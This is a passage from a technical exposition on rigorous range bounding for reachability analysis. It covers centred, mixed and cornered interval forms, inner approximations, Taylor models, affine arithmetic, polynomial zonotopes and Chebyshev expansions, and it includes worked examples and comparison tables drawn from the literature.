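| Mean-value form, derivative bounded as 3(x − 1)² | [0.997, 1.003] |
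| Slope form, slope bounded as (x − 1)² | [0.999, 1.001] |

The two formulas for the derivative are equal, but interval arithmetic gives [−1.17, 1.23] for one and [0, 0.03] for the other. The dependency effect still widens the derivative bound. It does less harm there because the mean-value form multiplies that bound by the small radius of the interval.

### Widening one variable at a time

With several variables, a program can tighten the derivative bounds by changing the variables in turn. For two variables, write the total change as

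f(x₁, x₂) − f(c₁, c₂) = [f(x₁, c₂) − f(c₁, c₂)] + [f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, c₂)].

In the first bracket x₂ stays at c₂, so the derivative with respect to x₁ needs a bound only for that value of x₂. The derivative with respect to x₂ still needs a bound over the whole box. This gives the mixed form, an idea that *Modal Intervals Revisited Part 2* (Goldsztejn, 2012) traces to a 1968 paper by Hansen. The bound it gives depends on the order of the variables, and a program can try several orders.

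Jafarpour and colleagues compare the forms on the function

f(x₁, x₂) = ( (x₁ + x₂)², x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ ),

with both inputs in [−0.1, 0.1]. The first output has the range [0, 0.04]. The second is linear in each variable separately, so its extremes lie at corners of the square, and its range is [−0.18, 0.22].

The natural form gives [0, 0.04] for the first output, since each variable occurs once in that output. For the second output, it gives [−0.2, 0.2] + 2 · [−0.01, 0.01] = [−0.22, 0.22].

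The centred form expands around (0, 0), where both outputs are 0. The Jacobian is

( 2(x₁ + x₂)  2(x₁ + x₂) )
( 1 + 2x₂  1 + 2x₁ ).

Over the square, both entries in the top row lie in [−0.4, 0.4] and both in the bottom row lie in [0.8, 1.2]. The first output is therefore within 0.1 · (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.08 of zero, and the second is within 0.1 · (1.2 + 1.2) = 0.24 of zero.

The mixed form evaluates the left-hand column at x₂ = 0. The column's top entry becomes 2x₁, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2], and its bottom entry becomes 1. The bounds improve to 0.1 · (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.06 and 0.1 · (1 + 1.2) = 0.22.

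Harapanahalli and colleagues use the same example but print ±0.24 for the mixed form's second output. The likely cause is a slip in their printed code, which has `2*x[1]*x[2]` as the last term, although Python calls the two entries of the input `x[0]` and `x[1]`. JAX moves an index that is too large to the nearest valid one instead of raising an error, according to its documentation page *The Sharp Bits*. The program would then have bounded x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂², whose mixed form is ±0.24.

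### Expanding at a corner

The point c need not be the centre of the box. Jafarpour and colleagues propose a cornered form, which expands around a corner instead, partly because this form combines well with bounds on a neural network controller.

At a corner, every variable can move in only one direction. On [0.2, 0.4], the derivative of x(1 − x) lies in [0.2, 0.6], so the function increases. Expanding at the left end gives

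0.16 + [0.2, 0.6] · [0, 0.2] = [0.16, 0.28],

whose lower bound is exact because the function cannot fall below its starting value. Expanding at the right end gives [0.12, 0.24], whose upper bound is exact. The true range has to lie in both intervals, so it lies in their overlap, [0.16, 0.24], which has no excess at all.

This works whenever the derivative bounds show that the function only rises or only falls in each variable, even if the interval is wide. For x³ on [−1, 1], the centred form gives [−3, 3], while the two cornered forms give [−1, 5] and [−5, 1], whose intersection is the exact range, [−1, 1]. But if the derivative changes sign, the cornered form can be worse than the centred one. For x² on [−1, 1], both cornered forms give [−3, 5], while the centred form gives [−2, 2].

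In the two-variable example, the square has four corners. At (−0.1, −0.1) the outputs are 0.04 and −0.18, and each variable can rise by up to 0.2. The cornered form there gives

- first output: 0.04 + 2 · [−0.4, 0.4] · [0, 0.2] = [−0.12, 0.20];
- second output: −0.18 + 2 · [0.8, 1.2] · [0, 0.2] = [−0.18, 0.30].

The opposite corner gives [−0.12, 0.20] and [−0.26, 0.22], and the other two corners each give [−0.16, 0.16] and [−0.26, 0.22]. The intersection of all four enclosures is [−0.12, 0.16] for the first output and [−0.18, 0.22] for the second, which is the second output's exact range.

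Widening one variable at a time helps here too. From the corner (−0.1, −0.1), x₁ varies first while x₂ stays at −0.1, so the second output changes at a rate of exactly 0.8. This corner alone now gives the output's exact range, −0.18 + [0, 0.16] + [0, 0.24] = [−0.18, 0.22].

### Intersecting several forms

The overlap of the enclosures given by any inclusion functions of the same function is also a valid enclosure, because every true value lies in all of them. The overlap runs from the largest lower bound to the smallest upper bound. The table gives the results of the hand calculation and the average running times that Jafarpour and colleagues measured.

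| Form | First output | Second output | Time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | [0, 0.04] | [−0.22, 0.22] | 1.9 |
| Centred | [−0.08, 0.08] | [−0.24, 0.24] | 16 |
| Mixed centred | [−0.06, 0.06] | [−0.22, 0.22] | 84 |
| Cornered, four corners | [−0.12, 0.16] | [−0.18, 0.22] | 62 |
| Mixed cornered, four corners | [−0.08, 0.12] | [−0.18, 0.22] | 228 |
| True range | [0, 0.04] | [−0.18, 0.22] | |

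These enclosures match those of Jafarpour and colleagues except for the upper bound of the mixed cornered form's first output, where they print 0.08 and the hand calculation gives 0.12.

No single form in the table is exact for both outputs. Intersecting the natural and cornered forms gives [0, 0.04] × [−0.18, 0.22], the smallest box that contains all the outputs. The cornered form is exact for the second output because that output increases in both variables.

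The extra accuracy takes time, and in these measurements the mixed cornered form took over 100 times as long as the natural form. The speed ranking depends on the software. In immrax, which compiles the calculation first, the mixed centred form was faster than the plain centred form (69 microseconds against 86) because fixing some variables at the centre replaces intervals with single numbers.

A program can also intersect the bounds after every operation instead of only at the end, as Rump's method does. For e^(xy) − x with x in [−1, 1] and y in [0, 2], the true range is about [0, 6.390], and the natural form gives [−0.865, 8.390]. At the final subtraction, Rump's slope bound lowers the upper end to 6.390, which is exact, while the natural form gives the better lower end.

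### Values that the function certainly attains

The derivative bound also yields an inner approximation. On [0.2, 0.4], x(1 − x) rises at a rate of at least 0.2. Moving from the midpoint to the right end therefore raises it by at least 0.02, and moving to the left end lowers it by at least 0.02. Since the function is continuous, it takes every value in between, so it attains all of

0.21 ± 0.02 = [0.19, 0.23].

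The outer bound uses the largest rate in J(X) and the inner bound uses the smallest. Goubault and Putot prove this for several variables in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*, using the smallest absolute rate for each. In the two-variable example, the second output changes at a rate of exactly 1 along the first leg of the mixed form and at least 0.8 along the second, so it attains every value in [−0.18, 0.18]. The first output's derivative bounds contain zero, so the method proves only that this output attains its central value, 0.

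An inner bound must be rounded inward rather than outward. If the program computes f(c) only to within a small interval, it must shrink the inner approximation by that uncertainty. The resulting set may be empty, which is still correct but gives no information.

With both bounds, an analyst can work out how much the outer bound could overestimate the true range without knowing that range. On [0.2, 0.4], the outer bound has width 0.12 and the inner bound 0.04, so the outer bound is at most three times as wide as the true range. On [0.25, 0.35], the widths are 0.05 and 0.03, so it is at most 1.67 times as wide. Goldsztejn uses the distance between the bounds to prove quadratic convergence, because the true range lies between them and the distance shrinks with the square of the input interval's width.

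Functions with several outputs are harder to handle because the range of each output doesn't determine which combinations of values occur. If two outputs both equal x, and x ranges over [−1, 1], each output attains every value in [−1, 1], but the pair (1, −1) never occurs. Goldsztejn's solution, which Goubault and Putot also use, assigns each input to one output. Whatever values the other inputs take, it must be possible to bring each output to its target value by adjusting the inputs assigned to it. A fixed-point theorem then shows that all the outputs can reach their targets at once.

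Goubault and Putot apply this to the pair

( 5x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4, x₁² + 5x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4 )

with both inputs in [0.9, 1.1]. Each output changes at a rate between 6.8 and 9.2 with its own input, and between −0.4 and 0.4 with the other. The outer bound on each output is ±0.96. Its own input can move an output by at least 0.68 either way, of which up to 0.04 may be needed to cancel the other input's effect. The function therefore attains every pair in [−0.64, 0.64]². Assigning the inputs the other way round proves nothing, because the cross effects may be zero. When no assignment works well, both papers look for a tilted box instead of an upright one. For several outputs, Goldsztejn proves only linear convergence.

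The same reasoning can treat a controller and a disturbance separately. Goubault and Putot consider u² − 2w, where a disturbance w takes some value in [2, 3], the controller then chooses u in [2, 3], and the aim is to find which values the controller can obtain whatever w is. At the centre, u = w = 2.5, the expression equals 1.25. The controller can move it by at least 2 in either direction and the disturbance by at most 1, so the controller can obtain any value in 1.25 ± (2 − 1) = [0.25, 2.25]. The exact range is [0, 3].

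To apply this to reachable sets, Goubault and Putot take f to be the function that maps a starting state to the state at time t. Their program needs enclosures of the final state from one central starting state and of the sensitivity matrix, which contains the derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state and the inputs. If the resulting inner set overlaps the unsafe set, this proves that the system can reach an unsafe state.

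The inner set can be much smaller than the enclosure. On the Brusselator, a two-variable model of an oscillating chemical reaction, the inner set's width was at worst 27.7% of the enclosure's, and the computation took 1.26 seconds. An earlier method reached 55% but reportedly took 89 seconds. On a standard benchmark with seven variables, the program took 24 seconds to compute both sets, while other tools took 1 to 20 seconds to compute the enclosure alone.

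## Taylor models

A Taylor model represents a function f on a box X by a polynomial p and an interval I. The polynomial approximates the function, and the interval, called the remainder, bounds the error everywhere on the box:

f(x) − p(x) ∈ I  for every x in X.

For example, the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 with the remainder [−0.0344, 0.0344] is a Taylor model of eˣ on [−0.5, 0.5]. A program can calculate with Taylor models much as it does with intervals, but the polynomial also shows how each quantity depends on the inputs.

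That record allows terms to cancel. Lanford (1987), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Analysis*, gives the example of repeatedly replacing x with x − hx, where h lies between 0 and 1. The true value shrinks, but interval arithmetic multiplies the interval's width by 1 + h at each step. Lanford advised cancelling as many terms as possible algebraically. Taylor models do this automatically. With h = 0.1, for example, adding the polynomials x and −0.1x gives 0.9x.

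### How the method developed

Moore combined Taylor polynomials with remainder intervals in his 1962 doctoral thesis, but he bounded the remainder in a separate calculation, using interval arithmetic to enclose the next Taylor coefficient over the whole box. The dependency effect could therefore widen the result. Neumaier writes that these bounds are often unduly pessimistic, especially for functions with a lot of cancellation. In a Taylor model, the program updates the remainder after every operation, using the polynomials it has at that point. Berz and Makino write in *High-Order Dependency Free Range Bounding for Validated Global Optimization* that this suppresses much of the dependency effect, even in the remainder.

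The method came from pure mathematics. *A Computer-Assisted Proof of the Feigenbaum Conjectures* (Lanford, 1981) announced a proof of conjectures about why many different systems become chaotic through the same pattern of repeated period doubling. The proof needed bounds on operations applied to whole sets of functions. Lanford described such a set by lower and upper bounds on the first N Taylor coefficients and a single bound on the total size of the later ones. He could then program the estimates using procedures for about ten elementary operations. He thought a person with a non-programmable calculator could do a minimal version of the calculations for the main theorems in a few days.

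In *A computer-assisted proof of universality for area-preserving maps*, Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer (1984) developed an arithmetic for functions of two variables. According to Neumaier, they published full details and Fortran code but left readers to extend the method to more variables. Other researchers had worked on similar methods around 1980 under the name "ultra-arithmetic", which Neumaier thinks was not widely adopted partly because few people were willing to work through its abstract presentation.

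Martin Berz's group independently developed a slightly different version and popularized it as "Taylor models" from 1996 on. The group had designed its software, COSY INFINITY, for particle beam physics. Makino and Berz (1999), in *Efficient Control of the Dependency Problem Based on Taylor Model Methods*, presented the method as a remedy for the dependency effect. In 2001, the group used Taylor models to compute guaranteed bounds on an asteroid's motion. Taylor expansions now dominate nonlinear reachability analysis. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, report that every tool that entered the yearly competition's nonlinear category in the last five years uses them.

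### The rules of calculation

If (p, I) and (q, J) are Taylor models of f and g on the same box, with polynomials of degree at most d, then their sum is (p + q, I + J) and their difference is (p − q, I − J).

Multiplication takes more work because the product pq can have degree up to 2d. The program keeps the terms of degree d or less and uses interval arithmetic to bound the others. Write B(r) for an interval that contains every value of the polynomial r on the box. The new remainder is

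B(terms of pq above degree d) + B(p)·J + B(q)·I + I·J.

The last three terms cover the errors of the two factors: p times the error of g, q times the error of f, and the product of the errors.

For functions such as the exponential or the sine, the program uses Taylor's theorem. If g has enough continuous derivatives, then

g(c + v) = g(c) + g′(c)·v + … + g⁽ᵈ⁾(c)·vᵈ/d! + g⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾(ξ)·vᵈ⁺¹/(d + 1)!

for some ξ between c and c + v. The last term is the Lagrange remainder. With d = 0, the formula is the mean value theorem.

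To apply a function g to a Taylor model, the program expands g around c, the constant term of the model's polynomial. It evaluates the powers of v, the model minus c, with the rules for sums and products, and bounds the Lagrange remainder with interval arithmetic. Division uses g(y) = 1/y, which requires that the enclosure of y not contain zero.

For e^(x²) on [−0.5, 0.5] at degree 2, the inner function is already a polynomial. Its constant term is 0, so v = x², which lies in [0, 0.25]. The formula gives

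1 + x² + x⁴/2 + e^ξ·x⁶/6.

The term x⁴/2 has too high a degree, so its range [0, 0.0313] goes into the remainder. The Lagrange remainder adds at most 0.0034. The resulting model is 1 + x² + [0, 0.0347], which bounds the function above by 1.285. Its true maximum is about 1.284.

A program must also allow for rounding in the coefficients. Eckmann and colleagues stored each coefficient as a narrow interval. COSY INFINITY stores ordinary floating-point numbers and corrects for the rounding errors afterwards. Neumaier had seen no convincing evidence that this was an essential improvement. Mistakes in such programs are easy to make. Qian and Platzer found errors that undermined the guarantee in two implementations of Taylor-model reachability algorithms (*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, 2026).

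### What cancels and what does not

The product eˣ·e⁻ˣ is 1 for every x. On [−0.5, 0.5], each factor lies between 0.607 and 1.649, so the natural form bounds the product by about [0.37, 2.72]. The mean-value form bounds the derivative eˣ·e⁻ˣ − eˣ·e⁻ˣ by ±2.35, although the true derivative is zero, and so gives 1 ± 1.18, which is no narrower.

At degree 2, the Taylor models of the factors are

eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.0344, 0.0344],
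e⁻ˣ = 1 − x + x²/2 + [−0.0344, 0.0344].

The remainders come from the Lagrange formula, in which e^ξ is at most 1.649 and x³ at most 0.125 in absolute value, so that the error is at most 1.649 · 0.125/6. Multiplying the polynomials gives

(1 + x + x²/2)(1 − x + x²/2) = 1 + x⁴/4.

The linear terms x and −x cancel. The quadratic terms x²/2, x²/2 and −x² also cancel, as do the cubic terms. The program keeps the 1 and moves x⁴/4, which lies in [0, 0.0157], to the remainder. Each polynomial is at most 1.625, so its product with the other factor's remainder contributes about ±0.056, and the product of the two remainders contributes about ±0.001. Altogether,

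eˣ·e⁻ˣ ∈ 1 + [−0.113, 0.129].

This enclosure is about a tenth as wide as the one from the natural form. The table also includes Moore's method and a Taylor model of degree 4.

| Method | Enclosure of eˣ·e⁻ˣ | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Natural form | [0.37, 2.72] | 2.35 |
| Mean-value form | [−0.18, 2.18] | 2.35 |
| Moore's separate remainder, degree 2 | [0.80, 1.20] | 0.39 |
| Taylor model, degree 2 | [0.88, 1.13] | 0.24 |
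| Taylor model, degree 4 | [0.998, 1.002] | 0.003 |

Taylor models remove the part of the dependency effect carried by terms of degree d or less. These terms have plain numbers as coefficients, so contributions from different occurrences of x add up or cancel exactly. Iraky and Sogokon (2026), in *TERA*, describe this as preserving functional dependencies.

The dependency effect still affects the remainders. The error of each polynomial is a function of x, but the program stores only an interval for it, so the two errors can vary independently. In this example, the true product is 1 and the polynomials multiply to 1 + x⁴/4, so the three error contributions add up to −x⁴/4. This sum always lies in [−0.0157, 0], but the program bounds it by ±0.113.

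This matters little on a small box, because the remainder is tiny even if the program overestimates it several times. Narrowing the interval to [−0.05, 0.05] makes the degree-2 enclosure about 2,600 times narrower, but the natural form's enclosure only 12 times narrower. On a wide set, a higher degree can make the bound worse.

Moore's method also cancels terms, but in a different place. At degree 2 it multiplies x³ by an enclosure of the product's third Taylor coefficient. That coefficient is zero, but interval arithmetic calculates it as

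−a/6 + a/2 − a/2 + a/6,  with a in [0.37, 2.72],

and treats the four occurrences of a as unrelated. This gives ±1.57, and multiplying by x³ gives ±0.196. On [−0.05, 0.05], however, a lies in [0.90, 1.11], the four terms almost cancel, and Moore's error bound of ±0.000017 is tighter than the Taylor model's [−0.000047, 0.000048]. The Taylor model has already moved the cubic parts of eˣ and e⁻ˣ into separate remainders, where they cannot cancel. Neumaier expects that calculating the remainder alongside the polynomial probably gains a factor of d + 1 on sufficiently narrow intervals, so this product is an exception.

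Remainders can also build up in a long calculation. Subtracting the degree-2 model of eˣ from itself cancels the polynomial but leaves a remainder of [−0.0688, 0.0688], twice as wide as the original. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) warns that passing remainders through several Taylor models in succession may produce a large error.

### Finding the range of the polynomial

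Turning a Taylor model into a box requires bounds on its polynomial, and calculating those bounds can bring back some of the dependency effect. For x(1 − x) on [0.2, 0.4], write x = 0.3 + 0.1t with t in [−1, 1]. At degree 2, the Taylor model is

0.21 + 0.04t − 0.01t²,

with no remainder apart from rounding. Bounding the terms separately gives [0.16, 0.25]. This is tighter than the mean-value form's [0.15, 0.27], but the true range is [0.16, 0.24]. The calculation let t be 1 in one term and 0 in the other.

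Halving the interval reduces the excess from 0.01 to 0.0025, so convergence is still only quadratic, although the polynomial represents the function exactly. Neumaier points out that convergence is only quadratic for Taylor models of any degree if the program bounds the polynomial by simple interval evaluation. Tasks that do not require the polynomial's range, such as integrating a function over a box, retain the full higher accuracy.

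Makino's thesis outlines a better way to bound polynomials whose linear part dominates. In the example, the linear part is largest at t = 1. Moving away from t = 1 lowers the linear part by 0.04 per unit of t and can raise the quadratic part by at most 0.01, so the maximum must lie within 0.01/0.04 = 0.25 of t = 1. The program discards the rest of the interval and rewrites the polynomial around the middle of [0.75, 1]. Bounding the new terms separately lowers the upper bound from 0.25 to 0.2402, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.24.

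### The number of coefficients

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to

(n + d)! / (n! · d!)

coefficients, the binomial coefficient "n + d choose d". The table gives the number for one output, with four variables, as in the car's state, and with twelve, as in an aircraft model.

| Degree | 4 variables | 12 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 13 |
| 2 | 15 | 91 |
| 4 | 70 | 1,820 |
| 6 | 210 | 18,564 |
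| 8 | 495 | 125,970 |

A reachability tool needs one polynomial for each state coordinate, so the twelve-dimensional system needs up to 21,840 coefficients at degree 4. Time and disturbances can add variables.

Many of these coefficients may be zero. For example, the car's horizontal velocity, x₄ cos x₃, depends on only two of the four state coordinates and is linear in the speed x₄, so its degree-2 Taylor polynomial has only 5 nonzero coefficients out of 15. A program that stores only the nonzero coefficients can therefore handle some systems at degrees that the table seems to rule out.

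Variable-length lists of polynomial terms are poorly suited to graphics processors, which work best with fixed-size arrays. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) therefore restricts the polynomials to linear or nearly quadratic ones. For twelve state variables and time, a linear polynomial has 14 coefficients, while one of degree 4 has up to 2,380. This restriction leaves more of the function in the remainder.

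### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic also keeps only linear terms, but it gives each new error a symbol of its own. It represents a quantity as

x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₘεₘ,

where the coefficients are known numbers and each symbol ε stands for an unknown value in [−1, 1]. Two quantities that share a symbol depend on the same source of uncertainty.

On [0.2, 0.4], x becomes 0.3 + 0.1ε₁ and 1 − x becomes 0.7 − 0.1ε₁. Their product is 0.21 + 0.04ε₁ − 0.01ε₁². The squared term lies in [−0.01, 0], so the program can replace it with −0.005 + 0.005ε₂, where ε₂ is a new symbol. The result is

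y = 0.205 + 0.04ε₁ + 0.005ε₂,

which lies in [0.16, 0.25].

A Taylor model of degree 1 stores the product as 0.21 + 0.04ε₁ + [−0.01, 0], which has the same range. The two methods differ when y occurs again later. Subtracting the Taylor model from itself leaves [−0.01, 0.01], whereas affine arithmetic gives 0 because both copies of y contain the same ε₂. Affine arithmetic loses the relationship between ε₂ and ε₁, but it tracks where the error occurs in later calculations.

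The number of symbols grows with the number of nonlinear operations, so a long calculation occasionally has to merge some of them. In 2002, Neumaier could find numerical comparisons of the method only with plain interval arithmetic, not with slope-based centred forms, and therefore declined to judge its merits.

Several quantities with shared symbols together describe a zonotope, the image of a box under a linear map plus a constant. With x in [0, 1], the pairs (x, 1 − x) form the zonotope

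(0.5, 0.5) + α(0.5, −0.5),  α in [−1, 1].

This is exactly the line segment that interval arithmetic had to replace with the unit square.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the symbols, so it can represent bent sets as well as straight-sided ones. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, define a form that, with the constant vector c written separately, is the set of all points

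c + Σᵢ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · α₂^E₂ᵢ · … · αₚ^Eₚᵢ) gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ,

where every α and every β ranges over [−1, 1]. The vectors gᵢ and hⱼ are called generators, and the exponents E are non-negative whole numbers. A factor α can appear in several terms, and each β appears in only one.

Any Taylor model on a box converts to this form. The program rescales the input variables to [−1, 1], which turns them into the factors α, and uses a β for each component of the remainder. With x = 0.5α, the Taylor model of eˣ gives the following set of pairs (x, eˣ):

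(0, 1) + α(0.5, 0.5) + α²(0, 0.125) + β(0, 0.0344).

The set is a curved strip of constant vertical thickness around the graph of the exponential. The smallest box that contains the graph has about fifteen times the strip's area.

Kochdumper and Althoff give every factor α a numerical identifier, so that a program combining two sets can identify the factors they share. For example, let x = 0.5 + 0.5α₁, so that 1 − x = 0.5 − 0.5α₁. If the program treats α₁ as the same factor in both, the sum is exactly 1 and the product is 0.25 − 0.25α₁², which has the correct range [0, 0.25]. If it instead uses a new factor α₂ for the second quantity, it includes combinations that never occur, and the results widen to [0, 2] for the sum and [0, 1] for the product. The wider sum is the Minkowski sum, which adds every element of one set to every element of the other and is the right operation for unrelated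 uncertainties, such as a state and a new disturbance. Kochdumper and Althoff report that reachable-set enclosures are significantly tighter when addition accounts for shared factors.

A polynomial map turns one polynomial zonotope into another, so sums and products need no remainder. Other functions need one. For example, Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope of any degree exactly equals the graph, over an interval, of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. Even for products, Kochdumper and Althoff compute only an approximate enclosure of the terms that involve the factors β, to save computing time.

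Polynomial zonotopes can also represent every bounded polytope, a set with flat faces such as a box or a pyramid. According to *Representation of Polytopes as Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019), Taylor models cannot represent all of them.

The word "sparse" in Kochdumper and Althoff's title refers to storage. An earlier format stored a generator for every product of factors up to a chosen degree. With 20 factors and degree 10, that makes 30,045,015 generators. The sparse format stores only the terms that occur and does not require choosing a maximum degree in advance.

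The number of terms still grows during a calculation, so tools periodically replace some of them with independent factors. For example, if x = 0.5 + 0.5α₁, then x(1 − x) = 0.25 − 0.25α₁², which a program can enclose by 0.125 + 0.125β. Both expressions have the range [0, 0.25], but the new one no longer shares a factor with x. If the program later subtracts the new expression from x, it gets [−0.25, 1], although the exact difference is x², which lies in [0, 1].

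## Where Taylor bounds stop improving with degree

If a program bounds a Taylor model's polynomial term by term, the resulting bound converges only quadratically, whatever the model's degree. A higher degree may therefore shrink the remainder but hardly improve the final bound.

Two functions from Neumaier show when a higher degree helps. The table gives the widths of their enclosures for x in [−0.1, 0.1].

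| Method | 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x) | 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural form | 0.252 | 0.222 |
| Centred form with slopes | 0.175 | 0.081 |
| Taylor model, degree 5 | 0.161 | 0.000004 |
| True range | 0.152 | 0 |

The three fractions on the right always add up to zero, and the Taylor model cancels them almost completely. The difference on the left has little to cancel. Nearly all of the Taylor model's excess there comes from bounding the polynomial term by term, so a higher degree would not remove it. Neumaier concluded that without cancellation the gains are slight and do not justify the much greater computational effort.

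### The dispute over range bounding

Members of Berz's group had written that Taylor models "offer a cure for the dimensionality curse", the exponential growth in computation as the number of variables increases. Neumaier replied in his 2002 review that in early experiments by Kearfott and Arazyan, Taylor models delayed this growth very little. He added that Taylor models, like centred forms, are weak on wide boxes. Corliss (2002) listed the points in a draft of the review for Berz to answer at a workshop.

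Much of the technical argument concerned Makino's method, which uses a polynomial's linear part to discard regions of the box. Neumaier's counterexample is

−x₁² − x₂² − … − xₙ²,  with every xᵢ in [0.1h, 1.1h].

In the expansion around the centre of the box, the linear term in each variable changes by 1.2h² across the box. Simple interval evaluation bounds each quadratic term by ±0.25h², so the computed width of all n quadratic terms is 0.5nh². With three or more variables, this exceeds 1.2h² and the method cannot discard anything. With the tighter rule for squares, the method fails at five variables instead. Shrinking h does not help because both quantities shrink at the same rate, so the error stays proportional to h².

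This matters most to programs that search for a minimum by splitting boxes. Neumaier cites an analysis by Kearfott and Du, who showed that clusters of small boxes near a minimum are unavoidable unless the error shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the box's width. But cubic accuracy is hard to compute in general. Kreinovich showed that finding the range over a box of width ε to within a constant times ε² is already NP-hard.

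Berz and Makino tested their methods on the cosine's power series up to x⁶⁰, a polynomial with a strong dependency effect. Compared with simple evaluation, Makino's method reduced the error of high-degree Taylor models by many orders of magnitude where the curve slopes, but made no visible difference at peaks and troughs. Neumaier's analysis is consistent with both findings, since he accepted that a good range method can make use of the full degree away from turning points.

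By 2004, Berz and Makino had two further methods with cubic accuracy. One, the quadratic dominated bounder, looks for the minimum of the polynomial's quadratic part on the box and on each of its faces, edges and corners. An n-dimensional box has 3ⁿ of these pieces, counting its interior, or 59,049 for ten variables. The program can usually rule out most of them, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with n, as expected from the NP-hardness result.

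Their quadratic fast bounder is cheaper and works near a minimum, where the quadratic part curves upward in every direction. It splits off a quadratic that is never negative and bounds only what is left. For example, take

x² + xy + y² + 0.1x³,  with x and y in [−0.1, 0.1].

The true minimum is 0, but bounding the terms separately gives a lower bound of −0.0101, because xy alone could be −0.01. The sum x² + xy + y² is never negative, so bounding these terms together leaves only the cubic term to lower the result, and the bound improves to −0.0001.

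In a test with ten variables, Berz and Makino surrounded a minimum with 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 boxes and counted how many each method failed to reject. Plain interval arithmetic left all of them, the centred form left 9,622,750, and the quadratic fast bounder left one. This shows that the quadratic fast bounder can prevent clusters, but the test function was an upward-curving quadratic, the easiest case for it. The bounder also does not reduce the number of boxes needed to cover a large region.

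Another way to bound the range is to write the polynomial in Bernstein form, as a weighted average of fixed coefficients. The weights vary over the box but are never negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial lies between its smallest and largest coefficients. The earlier example 0.21 + 0.04t − 0.01t², with t in [−1, 1], has the Bernstein coefficients 0.16, 0.22 and 0.24, and its exact range is [0.16, 0.24]. Neumaier notes that combining this method with a Taylor model can raise the order of accuracy to one more than the degree. The number of coefficients limits the method to problems with a low degree or few variables.

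### Why a wide set defeats a Taylor expansion

No range method can help if the remainder is large. Neumaier's example is 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on [−0.1, 0.1]. The function is smooth and stays between 0.476 and 1.003, but its Taylor bounds get worse as the degree rises.

The cause lies in the complex plane, where the real numbers form one axis. The denominator is never zero for a real x, but it is zero at two complex values, both at a distance of 0.1 from the origin. Points where a function becomes infinite like this are called poles. For functions like this one, a Taylor series converges only inside the disc around its centre that reaches to the nearest pole. For example, 1/(1 + x²) = 1 − x² + x⁴ − … has poles at i and −i, at a distance of 1 from the origin, and once x exceeds 1 each term of the series is larger in magnitude than the one before.

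Xie and Alanwar turn this into a limit on reachability tools. Let d be the distance from the centre of an interval to the nearest pole, N the degree and tol the largest error allowed, with tol below 1. They prove that, for functions whose nearest poles are a complex pair, the half-width that a Taylor expansion can certify is at most about

d · tol^(1/N)

when N is large. The second factor approaches 1 from below as N grows, so no high degree can certify a half-width greater than d.

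The result matters for control because engineers use the sigmoid σ(x/τ) = 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)) as a smooth switch between two modes of a controller. A smaller τ makes the switch sharper. The denominator is zero where e^(−x/τ) = −1, and the nearest such points are ±iπτ. The limit is therefore smallest for an interval centred on the switching point, where it is πτ, and rises to √(m² + π²τ²) for one centred a distance m away. With τ = 0.1, the limit at the switching point is 0.31.

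In Xie and Alanwar's measurements for τ = 1 and an allowed error of 10⁻⁶, the certified half-width rose from 0.22 at degree 4 to 1.42 at degree 16 and 2.37 at degree 48, but stayed below π.

### Chebyshev expansions

A Taylor polynomial is built from the function's value and derivatives at one point, whereas a Chebyshev interpolant of degree N matches the function at N + 1 points across the interval, with more of them near the ends. The interpolant's error falls faster with N when a larger ellipse, with its foci at the ends of the interval, can be drawn without reaching a pole of the function.

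A disc that covers a wide interval must also extend far above and below it, and so may contain a pole. An ellipse can be as thin as necessary. If the function has no pole on the interval itself, some ellipse around the interval always avoids the poles, and the Chebyshev error goes to zero as the degree rises. For an interval of half-width w with the nearest pole at a height d above its centre, each extra degree divides the error by roughly

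d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

On a very wide interval this factor is close to 1, and the degree required grows roughly in proportion to w/d. A high enough degree still works for any width.

For the sigmoid with τ = 1 on [−4, 4], the Chebyshev error shrinks by a factor of about 2.06 per degree, while the Taylor error grows by a factor of about 4/π = 1.27. At the ends of the interval, the Taylor terms of degree 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 have sizes 1.00, 1.33, 2.13, 3.45 and 5.60, while the Chebyshev terms of the same degrees are at most 0.56, 0.094, 0.022, 0.0050 and 0.0011. The table gives the largest errors that Xie and Alanwar found.

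| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 64 | 1,600,000 | 0.010 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, so the Taylor error is already large enough at degree 4 to make the approximation useless. Bernstein approximation, which some neural-network verifiers use, averages the function's values at evenly spaced points. It converges here, but doubling the degree does not quite halve the error.

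Replacing Taylor polynomials is an old idea. Neumaier mentions a comparison from the 1980s in which Chebyshev expansions seemed to be orders of magnitude more accurate. Xie and Alanwar's contribution is to use Chebyshev expansions with polynomial zonotopes to calculate reachable sets.

### What the change is worth in a closed loop

Xie and Alanwar compared Taylor and Chebyshev expansions in otherwise identical programs, with the same set representation and step size. They enlarged the initial set until the program could no longer compute an enclosure through the end of the run. The table shows how many times wider the initial set could be with degree-4 Chebyshev expansions than with degree-4 Taylor expansions. All these results are for discrete-time models.

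| System | Nonlinear function | Gain in width |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA), neural controller | sigmoid or tanh | 1.25–1.67 |
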